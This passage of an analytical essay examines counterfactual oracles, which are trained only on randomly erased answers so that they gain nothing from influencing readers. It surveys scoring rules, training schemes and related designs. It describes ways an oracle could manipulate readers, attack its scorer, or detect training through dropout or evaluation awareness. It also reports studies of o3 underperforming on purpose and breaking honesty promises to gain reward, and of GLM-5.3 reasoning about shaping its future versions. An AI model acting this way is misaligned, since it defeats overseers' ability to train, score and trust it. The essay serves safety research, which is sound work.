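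Another objection in the same discussion applies even to an oracle that cares about only one episode. In the few moments between its answer and the shutdown, another oracle might rescue it. The oracle might reason that earlier oracles built like itself probably gave the same kind of answer it is about to give. Sending the key would not cause a rescue, but it should make the oracle think it more likely that an earlier oracle also sent the key, escaped, and is about to free all the others. The reader who raised this wasn't sure a superintelligence would reason this way. The derivation excludes the problem by giving every live episode a reward of exactly zero, but in practice a designer can only shorten the gap in which something else might happen.

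### An erasure the oracle cannot influence

The second line replaces P(E | o) with the constant ε, which assumes that the answer has no effect on whether an erasure happens. A well-intentioned rule can easily break this assumption. Suppose the newspaper exempts every forecast above 90% from erasure so that urgent warnings reach its readers. An honest forecast of 5% has an expected squared error of 0.0475 and therefore an expected penalty of 0.000475. A forecast of 95% has no penalty because nobody scores it, so the oracle warns of a run that probably isn't coming.

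The scoring rule determines whether an oracle that could influence the draw would do better by avoiding erasure or by causing it. Under the squared error, an erased answer scores zero or below and a live answer gets zero, so the oracle would do better by avoiding erasure. The rule S_g with g(o) = o² differs from the squared error only by a term that the oracle normally can't influence, and for an honest forecast its expected value is the square of E[F | E]. That is positive unless the expectation is zero, so the oracle would do better by causing erasure. Both rules elicit the same honest forecast when the draw is independent of the answer, but neither protects the draw if the answer can affect it.

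The oracle also must not know the result of the draw when it answers. If it knew that its answer was live, every answer would score zero and it would have no reason to be accurate. The draw must also be independent of the world as well as of the answer. If erasures happened during power cuts, E[F | E] would be a forecast for days with power cuts.

### A scorer that nobody can manipulate

The last line assumes that F is independent of o after an erasure and that the reward is the number the scoring rule prescribes. But the system that scores an erased answer still reads it. A contributor to *problems with counterfactual oracles* traces manipulation to the oracle's ability to learn that a manipulative output earns a high reward. The contributor proposes keeping the output away from every person or system it could manipulate and leaving the scoring to a secure automated system.

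Scoring is easy to automate when the answer is a number. The program reads the bank's status from a source chosen in advance, subtracts the oracle's prediction and squares the difference. A person such as Alice can also supply F safely if she never sees the oracle's answer, though Armstrong warns that this takes great discipline, because she would have to enter her judgement dispassionately and without knowing the prediction.

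Longer answers make the scorer harder to secure. One entry in the contest asks the oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum during some future period. After an erasure, a machine-learning model scores the prediction by its similarity to the posts that people wrote. The entrant pointed out that the oracle might produce text that attacks the similarity model, in which case a simpler measure would be safer. Counting shared words, for example, is harder to attack, but it also rewards nonsense that contains the right words. A scorer that can detect such nonsense has to process the meaning of the text, which makes it more like a reader.

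The set-up also includes what Alice does after an erasure. Every answer she reads describes what would happen after an erasure, so what she would do then affects those answers. Armstrong tells her to wait until the question is resolved before asking it again. If she immediately asked a second oracle, its answer could influence the outcome used to score the first.

Bengio and colleagues have since formulated a broader condition called consequence-invariance. A training objective has this property if certain rearrangements of a prediction's consequences don't change the objective's value. They argue that training on such an objective does not directly select for predictors that favour one outcome over another. The counterfactual oracle's reward has a similar property for live answers, since nothing that follows a live answer affects R. But R still depends on what happens after erased answers,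 which is why the scorer and Alice's behaviour matter so much.

### Several answers at once

Because the oracle has no reason to misuse a long message, the design doesn't limit how much it can say. Alice can ask m questions under a single erasure, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

The oracle does best by reporting the conditional expectation of each quantity, E[F₁ | E] for the first, so it gains nothing by shading one answer to help another. This requires a single random draw that erases either all the answers or none. If Alice could read the first answer while the second was erased, the first could influence F₂. The oracle can also report the probability of an event A given E, which is E[I_A | E], where I_A is the event's indicator. It can report joint and conditional probabilities in the same way.

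Sometimes Alice wants to know which value of a quantity X is the most likely, and how likely it is. The oracle then names a value x and a probability o. Let p be the true probability of x after an erasure. Armstrong's reward for this question is

R = I_E · S_g(I_{X=x}, o), where S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

and g is convex and increasing. Whatever x the oracle names, its best o is p, as with any proper scoring rule. Setting o = p makes the second term zero on average, so the expected score after an erasure is g(p). Since g is increasing, the oracle gets the highest score by naming the value with the largest p. A decreasing g such as (1 − o)² would also produce a proper scoring rule, but the oracle would then name the least likely value it could think of.

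Anyone who uses the squared error can easily go wrong here. Suppose X is the winner of an election with three candidates, whose chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the oracle may also name someone who isn't standing.

| Person named | Probability, reported honestly | Expected score with g(o) = o² | Expected score with minus the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
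| Second candidate | 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Third candidate | 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Someone not standing | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the squared error, the oracle gets a perfect score by naming a person who can't win and giving that person zero probability of winning. The two rules differ by the term F², which is harmless as long as Alice chooses F. Here F is I_{X=x}, and because the oracle chooses x, it can influence F².

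For all of these questions, Alice must say in advance exactly what F is, which rules out "I'll know it when I see it" requests. The questions don't have to be about danger or money, though. Armstrong suggests that the design could produce a more impartial news aggregator, because he regards existing ones as weak manipulative oracles that feed readers stories confirming what they already think.

Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needs a reward function, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Such a system can work. Whenever an erasure happens, the operators add a special mark to the record just before the outcome. To get an answer, they take the history so far, append the mark and have the system predict the next item. As before, once the mark is there, the probability of each possible outcome must not depend on the erased prediction.

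This version also lets the operators check whether publishing a prediction could change the outcome. They can ask for a second prediction without the mark, and a large gap between the two is a warning that it could. For the bank, the prediction with the mark would be 5%, while a self-consistent prediction without it could be 10%, 60% or 90%.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong tested the reward rule on a small prediction task. There are 26 companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. In each episode, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units forecasts the profit of a randomly chosen company. If nobody reads the forecast, the company makes its ordinary profit b. If Alice and Eve read a forecast of p, the profit becomes

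0.7b + 0.6p.

The network learns only from episodes in which its forecast is erased. In the version of the experiment with O'Rorke, the unread profits b range from 0 to 25.

Take a company with b = 6. A well-trained network forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come exactly true, because it solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p. Armstrong's remark that the oracle can never correctly predict a profit once its prediction is known, unless that profit is 0, therefore holds for an oracle that forecasts unread profits but not for one that gives the self-consistent forecast. Heitzig's objection that the unread-world answer "describes the wrong world" applies to the forecast of 6, and Heitzig would presumably say the same of any forecast that publication makes false.

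Armstrong plots two errors against the number of erased episodes. The unread error compares unread forecasts with the profits made when nobody reads the forecast, and the live error compares live forecasts with the profits that follow them. The unread error falls as training proceeds. The live error starts lower, because even a random forecast moves the profit closer to the forecast, but it never falls below a certain level.

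That level follows from the formula, although this calculation is not Armstrong's. Once the network has learned to forecast b, the live profit is 1.3b and the error is 0.3b. The mean of b² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error on live answers should settle near 0.09 × 212.5, or 19.1. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the path if the forecasts grow in proportion to b.

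| Forecast | Mean squared error, unread | Mean squared error, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (roughly, before training) | 212.5 | 104.1 |
| Half of b | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| b (the goal of training on erased answers) | 0 | 19.1 |
| 1.75b (self-consistent) | 119.5 | 0 |

This matches the shape of Armstrong's plot, in which the live error starts smaller, then levels off while the unread error keeps falling. It also shows that 19.1 is a plateau and that a lower live error is possible. The network stops there because nothing in its training rewards it for reaching 1.75b. In Armstrong's early version, profits also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 around means from −2 to 23. In that version, the unread error can't settle below 1, and the live error should level off near 15.5.

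The experiment confirms that a network trained on erased answers learns to predict what profits will be when nobody reads its answers, even though most people would judge it by its live answers. This tests the reward rule, but the test is fairly easy, since any competent regression on the same data would do as well. A network this small has no model of Alice and cannot plan beyond the current forecast. It also cannot affect the random draw or the line of code that scores it, so the assumptions behind the derivation hold automatically.

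The forecaster also has little to gain from manipulation in this task. Each company has only one self-consistent forecast, and no forecast makes its profit less uncertain. The bank would be a harder test, because a forecaster scored on live answers does best there by announcing that a run is certain. The same forecaster trained only on erased answers should settle at 5%. It would be interesting to test whether it still did so once it was capable enough to work out what its live answers could achieve.

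## Training with erasures

Armstrong wrote his reward rule as if for a reinforcement learner, a program that tries out answers and adjusts according to the rewards it receives. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that supervised learning can be used instead. In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs match known correct answers, called labels. After an erasure, the eventual outcome serves as the question's label, so the erasure amounts to choosing that question as a training example.

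Dai requires that the oracle's output not influence the label, so the machine keeps the answer in protected storage until the label exists. People may see the question in the meantime, and may even write the label. Training must also continue for as long as the oracle is in use, so that it can adjust when the world changes, and the random draw must come only after the oracle has answered.

In the example of the newspaper's bank, the erasure rate is 1%, so the network stays unchanged after 99 forecasts in 100. After an erased forecast o, the machine waits a week and looks up F, which is 1 if there was a run and 0 if not. It then adds 2η(F − o) · ∂o/∂θ to each parameter θ of the network, where η is a small step size.

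This is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error (F − o)², with F treated as a fixed number and only o corrected. Treating F as fixed is accurate for a day when nobody read the forecast, because F did not depend on o that day.

### Training cases that look like live ones

Paul Christiano had already described the procedure as "counterfactual oversight" in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He starts from the usual workflow, in which developers collect and label data, train a system and then deploy it. The data can go out of date, and they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. The newspaper's own archive has a further problem, because any forecasts the paper printed have influenced the outcomes recorded there. Christiano's ideal training set is a random sample of the cases the system actually faces. Labelling every case by hand would cost too much,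 so he proposes labelling a small random fraction and training on it continuously.

The order of events matters here. Because the draw comes after the answer, and the learner can't predict it,

P(erasure | question, answer, everything the oracle knows) = ε

in every case. Whatever the oracle does in live episodes, it must do equally often in erased ones, where training can correct it. Historical data offer no such guarantee. A capable model may recognise old questions by their dates or their style, and behave well only on those.

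The guarantee only limits how often manipulative answers occur, though. If 1,000 erased answers include no manipulative ones, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but there could still be about 300 manipulative answers among the 99,000 live ones from the same period. A single disastrous answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers before training can correct the behavior.

Christiano thought the full procedure would usually be overkill. He doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases, and valued the design mainly as an extreme case that is robust and still takes fairly few resources. His view that the procedure is overkill seems harder to defend for models that can tell when they are in training.

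Dai's version discards the outcomes of live episodes, but Armstrong's version for a plain sequence predictor, which adds a special mark to the record after each erasure, can learn from the whole record. The predictor could use 99,000 live weeks to learn how banks behave in general and the 1,000 marked weeks to learn what changes when nobody reads the forecast. With too few marked weeks, it might ignore the mark and predict what happens after publication. Training must also treat the printed forecasts as fixed parts of the record. If the predictor could be rewarded for choosing a forecast that made the next outcome easy to predict, the original problem would return.

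Armstrong also considers an oracle that receives no mark but has a causal model of the world. It can choose the answer that best fits the outcome, assuming an erasure happens.

Christiano wasn't sure that a learner needs the erasures at all. In ordinary training, he argued, developers look for parameters that would have predicted the existing data well. Other systems, including earlier versions of the same oracle, were in use when those data came about, so no candidate set of parameters gets credit for outcomes it caused. He accepted that repeated retraining would converge on a self-consistent answer, and asked why that would be bad. One possible reason comes from the bank example, where the final forecast depends on the starting one. If the paper prints 5% and retrains on the result, the forecast moves to 8.5%, then 9.4%, and settles at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it climbs to 90%.

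### The price of a scored answer

To get n scored answers, the oracle must answer about n/ε questions. For 1,000 scored answers this gives:

| Erasure rate | Questions needed | Live answers in the meantime | Time at 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 100 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 days |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 days |

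Users lose 1,000 answers whatever the erasure rate, ε. A higher rate shortens training and reduces the number of live answers people receive from an oracle that is still learning, so it makes sense to start with a high rate and lower it as the oracle improves. Changing the rate is safe because ε doesn't affect which answer scores best. The rate can also differ between kinds of question, as long as the designer fixes it before the oracle answers. Each scored case then needs a weight of 1/ε, because the kinds of question with high rates would otherwise count too much in training.

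At one question a day, the newspaper would need 274 years to ask 100,000 questions about one bank. It would have to ask about thousands of banks and hope that what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

Slow outcomes make this worse. If a question takes a year to resolve and the oracle answers 1,000 a day at an erasure rate of 1%, the first correction arrives after a year, when 3,650 erased answers are waiting for their labels. Asking about the same bank every day can also contaminate the labels. If Monday's one-year forecast is erased but the paper prints Tuesday's, people have still read a forecast about that bank. The draw therefore has to cover a whole bank for a whole year, so each scored case requires a year without published forecasts about that bank. The random draw gives no guarantee that an oracle trained on questions that resolve within days will generalise to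 slower ones, because the slow questions are never in the training sample. Designers will still be tempted to train this way to avoid the delays.

### Zero rewards, skipped episodes and pre-training

Armstrong's rule gives live episodes a reward of zero, so when ε is small, nearly every entry in the oracle's history is a question, an answer and a zero. Michaël Trazzi, who discussed the design with Armstrong, feared that these zeros could mislead the oracle so badly that it never learned anything. According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought a zero would at worst slow learning down.

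Who is right depends on the algorithm. In Dai's supervised version, a live episode has no label and causes no update, so it can't mislead the learner. A policy-gradient learner makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. With squared error, the average is slightly negative, so every live answer's probability gets a tiny push upwards, but these pushes cancel out over many episodes.

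Trazzi's worry applies to a learner that keeps an average reward for each answer it has tried. A live answer gets a reward of zero, which is also the best possible score under the squared error, so an answer that has only been given live looks perfect. At an erasure rate of 1%, an answer given 50 times has a 61% chance of never having been scored. A learner that stops exploring early could settle on a false alarm just because that answer was never scored.

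Another reader asked why the oracle shouldn't just skip the update after a live episode, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Training on erased episodes would still discourage the oracle from aiming for accuracy when people read its answer. The oracle has to answer before the draw, so if it had that aim, it would forecast a certain bank run on erased days too, and training would correct it there.

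Trazzi also worried about the start of training, when the oracle's answers are close to random and people read most of them. If ε were as small as the chance of producing a dangerous message by accident, the oracle could produce one before it had learned much. Another commenter thought that chance was infinitesimal, which seems right for long messages. Pre-training removes most of the problem anyway, because the oracle first learns from historical data while nobody reads its answers. Erasures then keep it up to date.

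Trazzi accepted this combination but said it isn't very original, since it amounts to training in a sandbox and then deploying with nearly fixed weights. The erasures add Christiano's random sample of live cases, but they don't make the adjustment safe. Dai warns that after a large change in the world, an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", until it has adjusted.

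### Designs with fewer erasures, or none

Training with erasures has the drawback of losing one answer for every answer it scores, and some questions can't go unanswered. Several designs therefore model a world in which nobody reads the answer, instead of actually erasing it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) represents training with erasures as two influence diagrams. A square stands for the AI's decision, a diamond for its reward, and arrows for influence. An AI has both a motive and the means to change something if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. For an ordinary oracle, such a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Each of the two diagrams breaks this path. In the first, people read the answer, but the reward is always zero, so no arrow reaches it. In the second, nobody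 reads the answer, so no arrow leads from it to the world. The oracle then still has a motive to influence the world, but no means to do so.

The twin-network diagram of Everitt and colleagues joins the read and unread copies of the world through shared background causes, such as the bank's finances. It defines the oracle's goal but not how to train it. To compute the reward, someone must either observe an outcome from the unread copy through a real erasure or estimate it.

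The diagrams also idealise the oracle as perfectly rational and as "knowing" its set-up, through its design or pre-training. The oracle must reason causally, without treating its own choice as evidence about earlier events. If it treated its answer as evidence of what other oracles had already done, a diagram without an arrow for that link would miss the resulting incentive.

The planner in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* relies entirely on an estimate of what would happen if people didn't see its answers. One part of the system learns a model of the world from observation. The planner uses a copy of this model, edited so that people always see a blank screen. It chooses the text that would best describe that blank-screen world two time steps later, and shows every answer to people in the real world.

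Holtman notes that the learning part has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. He treats Armstrong's erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. Alternatively, the system could look for occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

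In the bank example, records of live forecasts could teach the planner the curve from the first section, on which a printed forecast of 0% leads to an 8.1% chance of a run. But the chance is 5% on days without a forecast, and the planner can't learn this from the curve, because readers react differently to a printed zero than to a missing forecast. Telling the two figures apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 observations of days without a forecast. A designer who uses Holtman's planner should probably keep a few real erasures to test it, even if it doesn't train on them, because otherwise nobody will find out whether its answers about the unread world are right.

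Armstrong has a more general formula for ignoring one route of influence, which also works for AIs that act. Let b be the variable the AI shouldn't exploit, such as what readers believe after the forecast, and let â be a default action, such as printing nothing. The AI then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(b = β | â) · E[S | b = β, a],

where S is the score and the sum runs over all values β that b can take. The beliefs are those that would follow the default, while everything else follows from the actual choice. Any value of b that can occur under the default must also be possible under every other action, and the AI needs enough data to estimate the terms. One of Armstrong's readers suggested collecting these data with random answers and a random decision about whether to read each one. In his view, that made the zero rewards and shutdowns unnecessary.

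Bengio and colleagues go furthest by removing the feedback altogether. Training depends only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's prior probabilities. Developers may record later outcomes as ordinary observations and include them in a larger dataset for a new run, but they must not use those outcomes to choose between saved versions of the current predictor, since that would reward versions for their effects. The predictor can reason about a world in which nobody reads its prediction, and it treats a deployed prediction as an outside intervention. The surrounding software can also withhold a prediction.

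Instead of showing that the best answer is harmless, as the argument for counterfactual oracles does, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any band of predictors with roughly equal training loss. C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make. C should be small because nothing in training rewards a prediction for its effects. The bound doesn't cover harm from a few ordinary errors, and it assumes nobody has rigged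 the data or priors.

This design does not use Christiano's random sample. The predictor trains on old data, so it may well be able to tell training from use, and its safety depends on it having no reason to act on the difference. Slower feedback also remains between runs. The next predictor's dataset includes events that the last one influenced, and a company will keep the methods that produced predictors that did well in use. Over several generations, this could favour predictors with convenient effects, even if every run followed the rules.

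### Learners that look past the episode

All the versions with real erasures assume that training produces an oracle with a single-episode objective. In the discussion under Dai's post, the commenter Ofer described an algorithm that seems to treat each episode separately but doesn't. It replaces the model with a random one after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. Each update depends only on the current episode, but a model that remains for a long time must be one whose behaviour also leads to success in later episodes.

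Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't do this, because each step moves away from parameters that make the current loss worse, even if they would improve later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use converge, at least roughly, on maximizing the reward within an episode. Evan Hubinger was less reassured. He thought models that care about the future may be easier for training to find, particularly when they act in a real world that doesn't reset between episodes. Dai thought this less likely for a supervised oracle, which doesn't need to plan over several steps.

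Christiano also objected to the usual argument in such cases, which infers that a model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't earn reward. He wanted arguments about which models a training method would select. The algebra for the counterfactual oracle is the kind of argument he distrusted, because it identifies the best answer for a system that already pursues the reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested selection directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied a learner that improves its results by changing the data it will face later. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner can accept a loss now for an easier task later, much like an oracle that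 starts a panic.

Plain gradient descent passed this test and almost never made the sacrifice. Population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often failed it. Large populations and frequent replacement made failure more likely, even though no learner received credit for anything beyond the current step.

An erasure scheme could fail in the same way. For example, a developer might run ten counterfactual oracles at ten newspapers in different cities, and each month replace the worst scorer with a copy of the best. If one oracle's live forecasts ruin the local banks, its later questions become easy and it scores well on the erased ones. The copying then spreads that oracle to other newspapers, even though every live answer earned exactly zero.

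Another test by Krueger and colleagues bears on the assumption that the oracle reasons causally. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point on the next move, so an agent that values only the current reward should defect. Krueger and colleagues set a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action from experience, to give future rewards no weight. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time, which an influence diagram for a single round would not have predicted. Because the Q-learner usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds that its previous cooperation had already improved, and it attributed the higher reward to the current move.

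Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one gives up reward now, the next one gets the later benefit. In the simple tests this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly normal levels, though with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still reached 20% at times. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further. For the newspapers, swapping would mean rotating the oracles between cities, which only helps if a panic in one city doesn't spread to the others. It's simpler not to select oracles by scores earned in a world their own live answers have shaped, and Bengio and colleagues also require this.

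In 2019 Dai wanted a general way to tell which algorithms produce models that optimize for outcomes beyond the current episode. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for the kind of measurement this calls for, because it covers how to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from current models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier reading a model's internal activations could distinguish evaluation from deployment in every model tested. The classifier worked before fine-tuning and did considerably better afterwards. This is a problem for training on historical data or special test questions. It matters less for erasures, because the erased questions come from the same stream as the live ones. Designers can also use the method as a check, by training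 a classifier to predict the draw from the activations behind each answer. If it beats chance, information about the draw is leaking to the model.

Dropout could allow an oracle to distinguish training from use, whatever the question. Many training programs use this technique, which sets random parts of a network's activations to zero during training and is switched off in use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked eight open models which sentence had been disturbed. When the dropout was strong enough, every model was right at least 80% of the time, and most were always right. As far as their documentation shows, none of the models had been trained with dropout.

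A supervised oracle could learn to be honest only in training if the trainer waits for the label and then runs the old question through the network again with dropout on, having left it off for the live answer. Questions are still selected for training at random, but dropout gives the network a way to recognise the training pass. The trainer can fix this by leaving dropout off or by using it for live answers too. Many recent language models omit dropout anyway.

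The derivation also assumes that the oracle tries to earn its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reinforcement learning can make models do this. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's o3, from before any safety training, on invented documents. Some documents claimed that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, others that it rewards honesty. A late version of the model broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87% of cases after training on the first kind of document and in 9% after training on the second. An earlier version did so in 40% and 24% of cases.

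For most purposes this is a defect, but a counterfactual oracle depends on it. It is also why the oracle must not learn the result of the draw. Live answers are not graded, and Højmark and colleagues note that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers want.

It is less clear whether such a model seeks reward only for the current episode. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3's reasoning during training. In one transcript the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which closely matches a single-episode objective. But in a test where a high score would supposedly stop the model's deployment, the finished o3 deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of cases, up from 1.7% before the last stages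 of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for its deployment were at least part of the reason. The model also often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so it may not have had a consistent notion of where an episode ends.

The most direct evidence against the assumption comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might change later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning would serve other goals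 equally well. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. "Occasionally" doesn't specify how often this happens, and the transcripts come from tests of a general-purpose model, not from an oracle in training. Still, they show that a current model can consider effects beyond the episode without being asked.

Erasures offer some protection even against an oracle like this. If it wants to avoid being changed, it does best to be accurate when its answer will be erased, because an accurate answer leads to only a small correction. It can't tell which answers will be erased, so it has to be accurate in general. If live episodes cause no update, it also can't use them to train its successors, except by persuading the people who read its answers.

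How strong this protection is depends on the erasure rate. Suppose the oracle attaches some value V to what a live false alarm would achieve, measured in the same units as its score. The false alarm costs it about 0.90 if an erasure happens, so honesty pays only if

V < 0.90 · ε / (1 − ε).

At an erasure rate of 1%, any V above 0.009 gives the oracle enough incentive. The threshold rises to 0.10 at a rate of 10% and 0.90 at 50%. A higher rate is much less effective against an oracle that would gain from easier questions later, because the later rewards also grow with ε. In the earlier example, the false alarm became worthwhile after 19 further questions at an erasure rate of 1%, and it would still become worthwhile after 37 at 50%.

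## Judging a recommendation against an option drawn at random

A machine can score an erased forecast because the bank fails or survives whether or not anyone read the forecast. But if the oracle recommends a medical treatment and nobody reads the recommendation, no patient takes the treatment because of it, so the machine has nothing to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors test it after an erasure. Doctors can promise to test one treatment but can't test a hundred, and if they tested only the one the oracle named, the erased answer would influence the world again. Several designs avoid this problem by picking an option from the list at random, either as a standard of comparison or for people to try.

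### A lucky draw from a thousand stocks

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI names one of a thousand stocks. If the AI fails to start, a random draw picks the stock instead. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed the other 999, the investors announce that the advice was good. With a random draw, the probability of this announcement, A, is 1/1000.

The AI has the same kind of impact penalty as in the noise baseline, but the comparison now holds A fixed instead of the message:

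R = max over V of |P(V|X,A) − P(V|¬X,A)|.

As before, V is a coarse description of the world and X is the event that the AI starts. The AI must leave the world looking as it would if a random draw had been lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump" because it makes likely what the investors might have achieved anyway. They use an announcement, A, because it is easier to define than success. An AI told to bring about A could fake the announcement, but here A only picks out worlds where no AI ran, and in those worlds it is a fair sign of success.

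In an earlier version, *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong put a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain, in the box with the AI. If the AI didn't start, the emulation had three subjective weeks to write investment advice. Armstrong supposed that this advice had a 0.1% chance of earning ten million dollars within a year. Nobody could check that figure, and he expected problems if the AI and the ideal reasoner who judges its impact estimated it differently. He later replaced the emulation with a chatbot or, for questions with a fixed list of answers, a random draw. He preferred the random draw because its base rate is exact.

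The base rate limits how dangerous the lucky random world can be. For any harm H,

P(H|A,¬X) = P(H and A|¬X) / P(A|¬X) ≤ P(H|¬X) / P(A|¬X),

because H and A can't happen together more often than H happens at all. If H has a one-in-a-million chance when a random draw names the stock, its chance in the lucky world is at most 0.000001 / 0.001, or one in a thousand.

That is the worst case, in which H happens only when the named stock wins. The bound is far too pessimistic for most harms. A uniform draw picks the winning stock with probability 1/1000 whatever the market does, so a one-in-a-million chance of a war or an earthquake is still one in a million after we learn that the draw picked the winner. The factor of 1,000 matters for harms that depend on which stock the draw names, for example because the investors' money lets that company do something it otherwise couldn't.

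### Where the bound stops protecting

A single bad item on the list can make the bound useless. Suppose one of the thousand companies will certainly cause a disaster if it gets the investors' money. It is drawn one time in a thousand, so P(H|¬X) is 1/1000 and the bound is 1. To keep the probability of a harm below one in a thousand, the designers must vet every item to make sure that none carries more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of it. Armstrong also suggests letting internet users submit the answers from which the AI chooses, in which case one hostile submission among a thousand would be enough to make the bound useless.

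The choice of A matters too. Suppose the investors announce success when the named stock rises a hundredfold, instead of when it beats the others. Suppose also that hyperinflation has a one in 2,000 chance of happening and would lift every stock that far, while a random stock otherwise has a one in 100,000 chance of rising that much. Then about 98% of the worlds where a random pick succeeds are worlds with hyperinflation, and an AI that caused hyperinflation would produce a world much like them. Ranking the stocks against each other avoids this, because hyperinflation doesn't help one stock beat the rest.

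A should not be too rare either. Armstrong advised keeping its probability above about one in 10,000, because odd things start to happen in less likely worlds. If the AI names a stock every month and A requires twelve winners in a row, the random draw succeeds with probability 10⁻³⁶ and the bound rules nothing out, so each month needs its own comparison. One of Armstrong's readers described the base rate as a way to trade usefulness against risk. Advice that luck would almost never produce can be very profitable, but it might make money by setting off a market crash or a civil war.

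Even with a good list and a good A, the bound only describes the lucky random world, and nothing but the penalty ties the AI's world to it. Let d be half the sum of the differences |P(V|X,A) − P(V|¬X,A)| over all V. For any harm that the descriptions record,

P(H|A,X) ≤ P(H|A,¬X) + d.

This requires the summed version of the penalty, not the maximum. If the task is worth at most 1 to the AI and some acceptable option has no penalty, the AI will never accept a d above 1/μ, where μ is the penalty's weight. Keeping d below 0.001 then requires a μ of at least 1,000.

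But naming a good stock may carry a penalty. Suppose the AI gives its favourite a 5% chance of beating the rest. In the AI's world, A implies that this stock won, while in the random world A is compatible with any winner, and this stock won with probability 5%. If the descriptions include share prices, as Armstrong and Levinstein's list does, d is at least 0.95. With a μ of 1,000, the AI would do better to name a stock at random. The designers could hold the named stock fixed as well as A, but that would exempt the content of the message from the penalty, as the noise baseline does. It seems better to leave the performance of the listed stocks out of the descriptions.

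The comparison also leaves out every world where the AI's stock loses. An AI could prepare a fallback plan that starts only if its stock is losing, and no penalty would apply as long as A never followed. The laser example with Alice's robot has the same flaw.

### Drawing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits harm without a penalty. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan crashes the market, an AI that maximises profit chooses that plan.

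A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that ordinary investors make. It ranks these actions by expected profit, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and draws one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q shrinks it approaches the best action the base allows. Because it divides the surviving probabilities by q, it never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base does. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm that a does, then

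Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

Suppose that one in a million ordinary trades would crash the market, and that those trades are also the most profitable. A maximiser makes one of them every time. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes one with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000.

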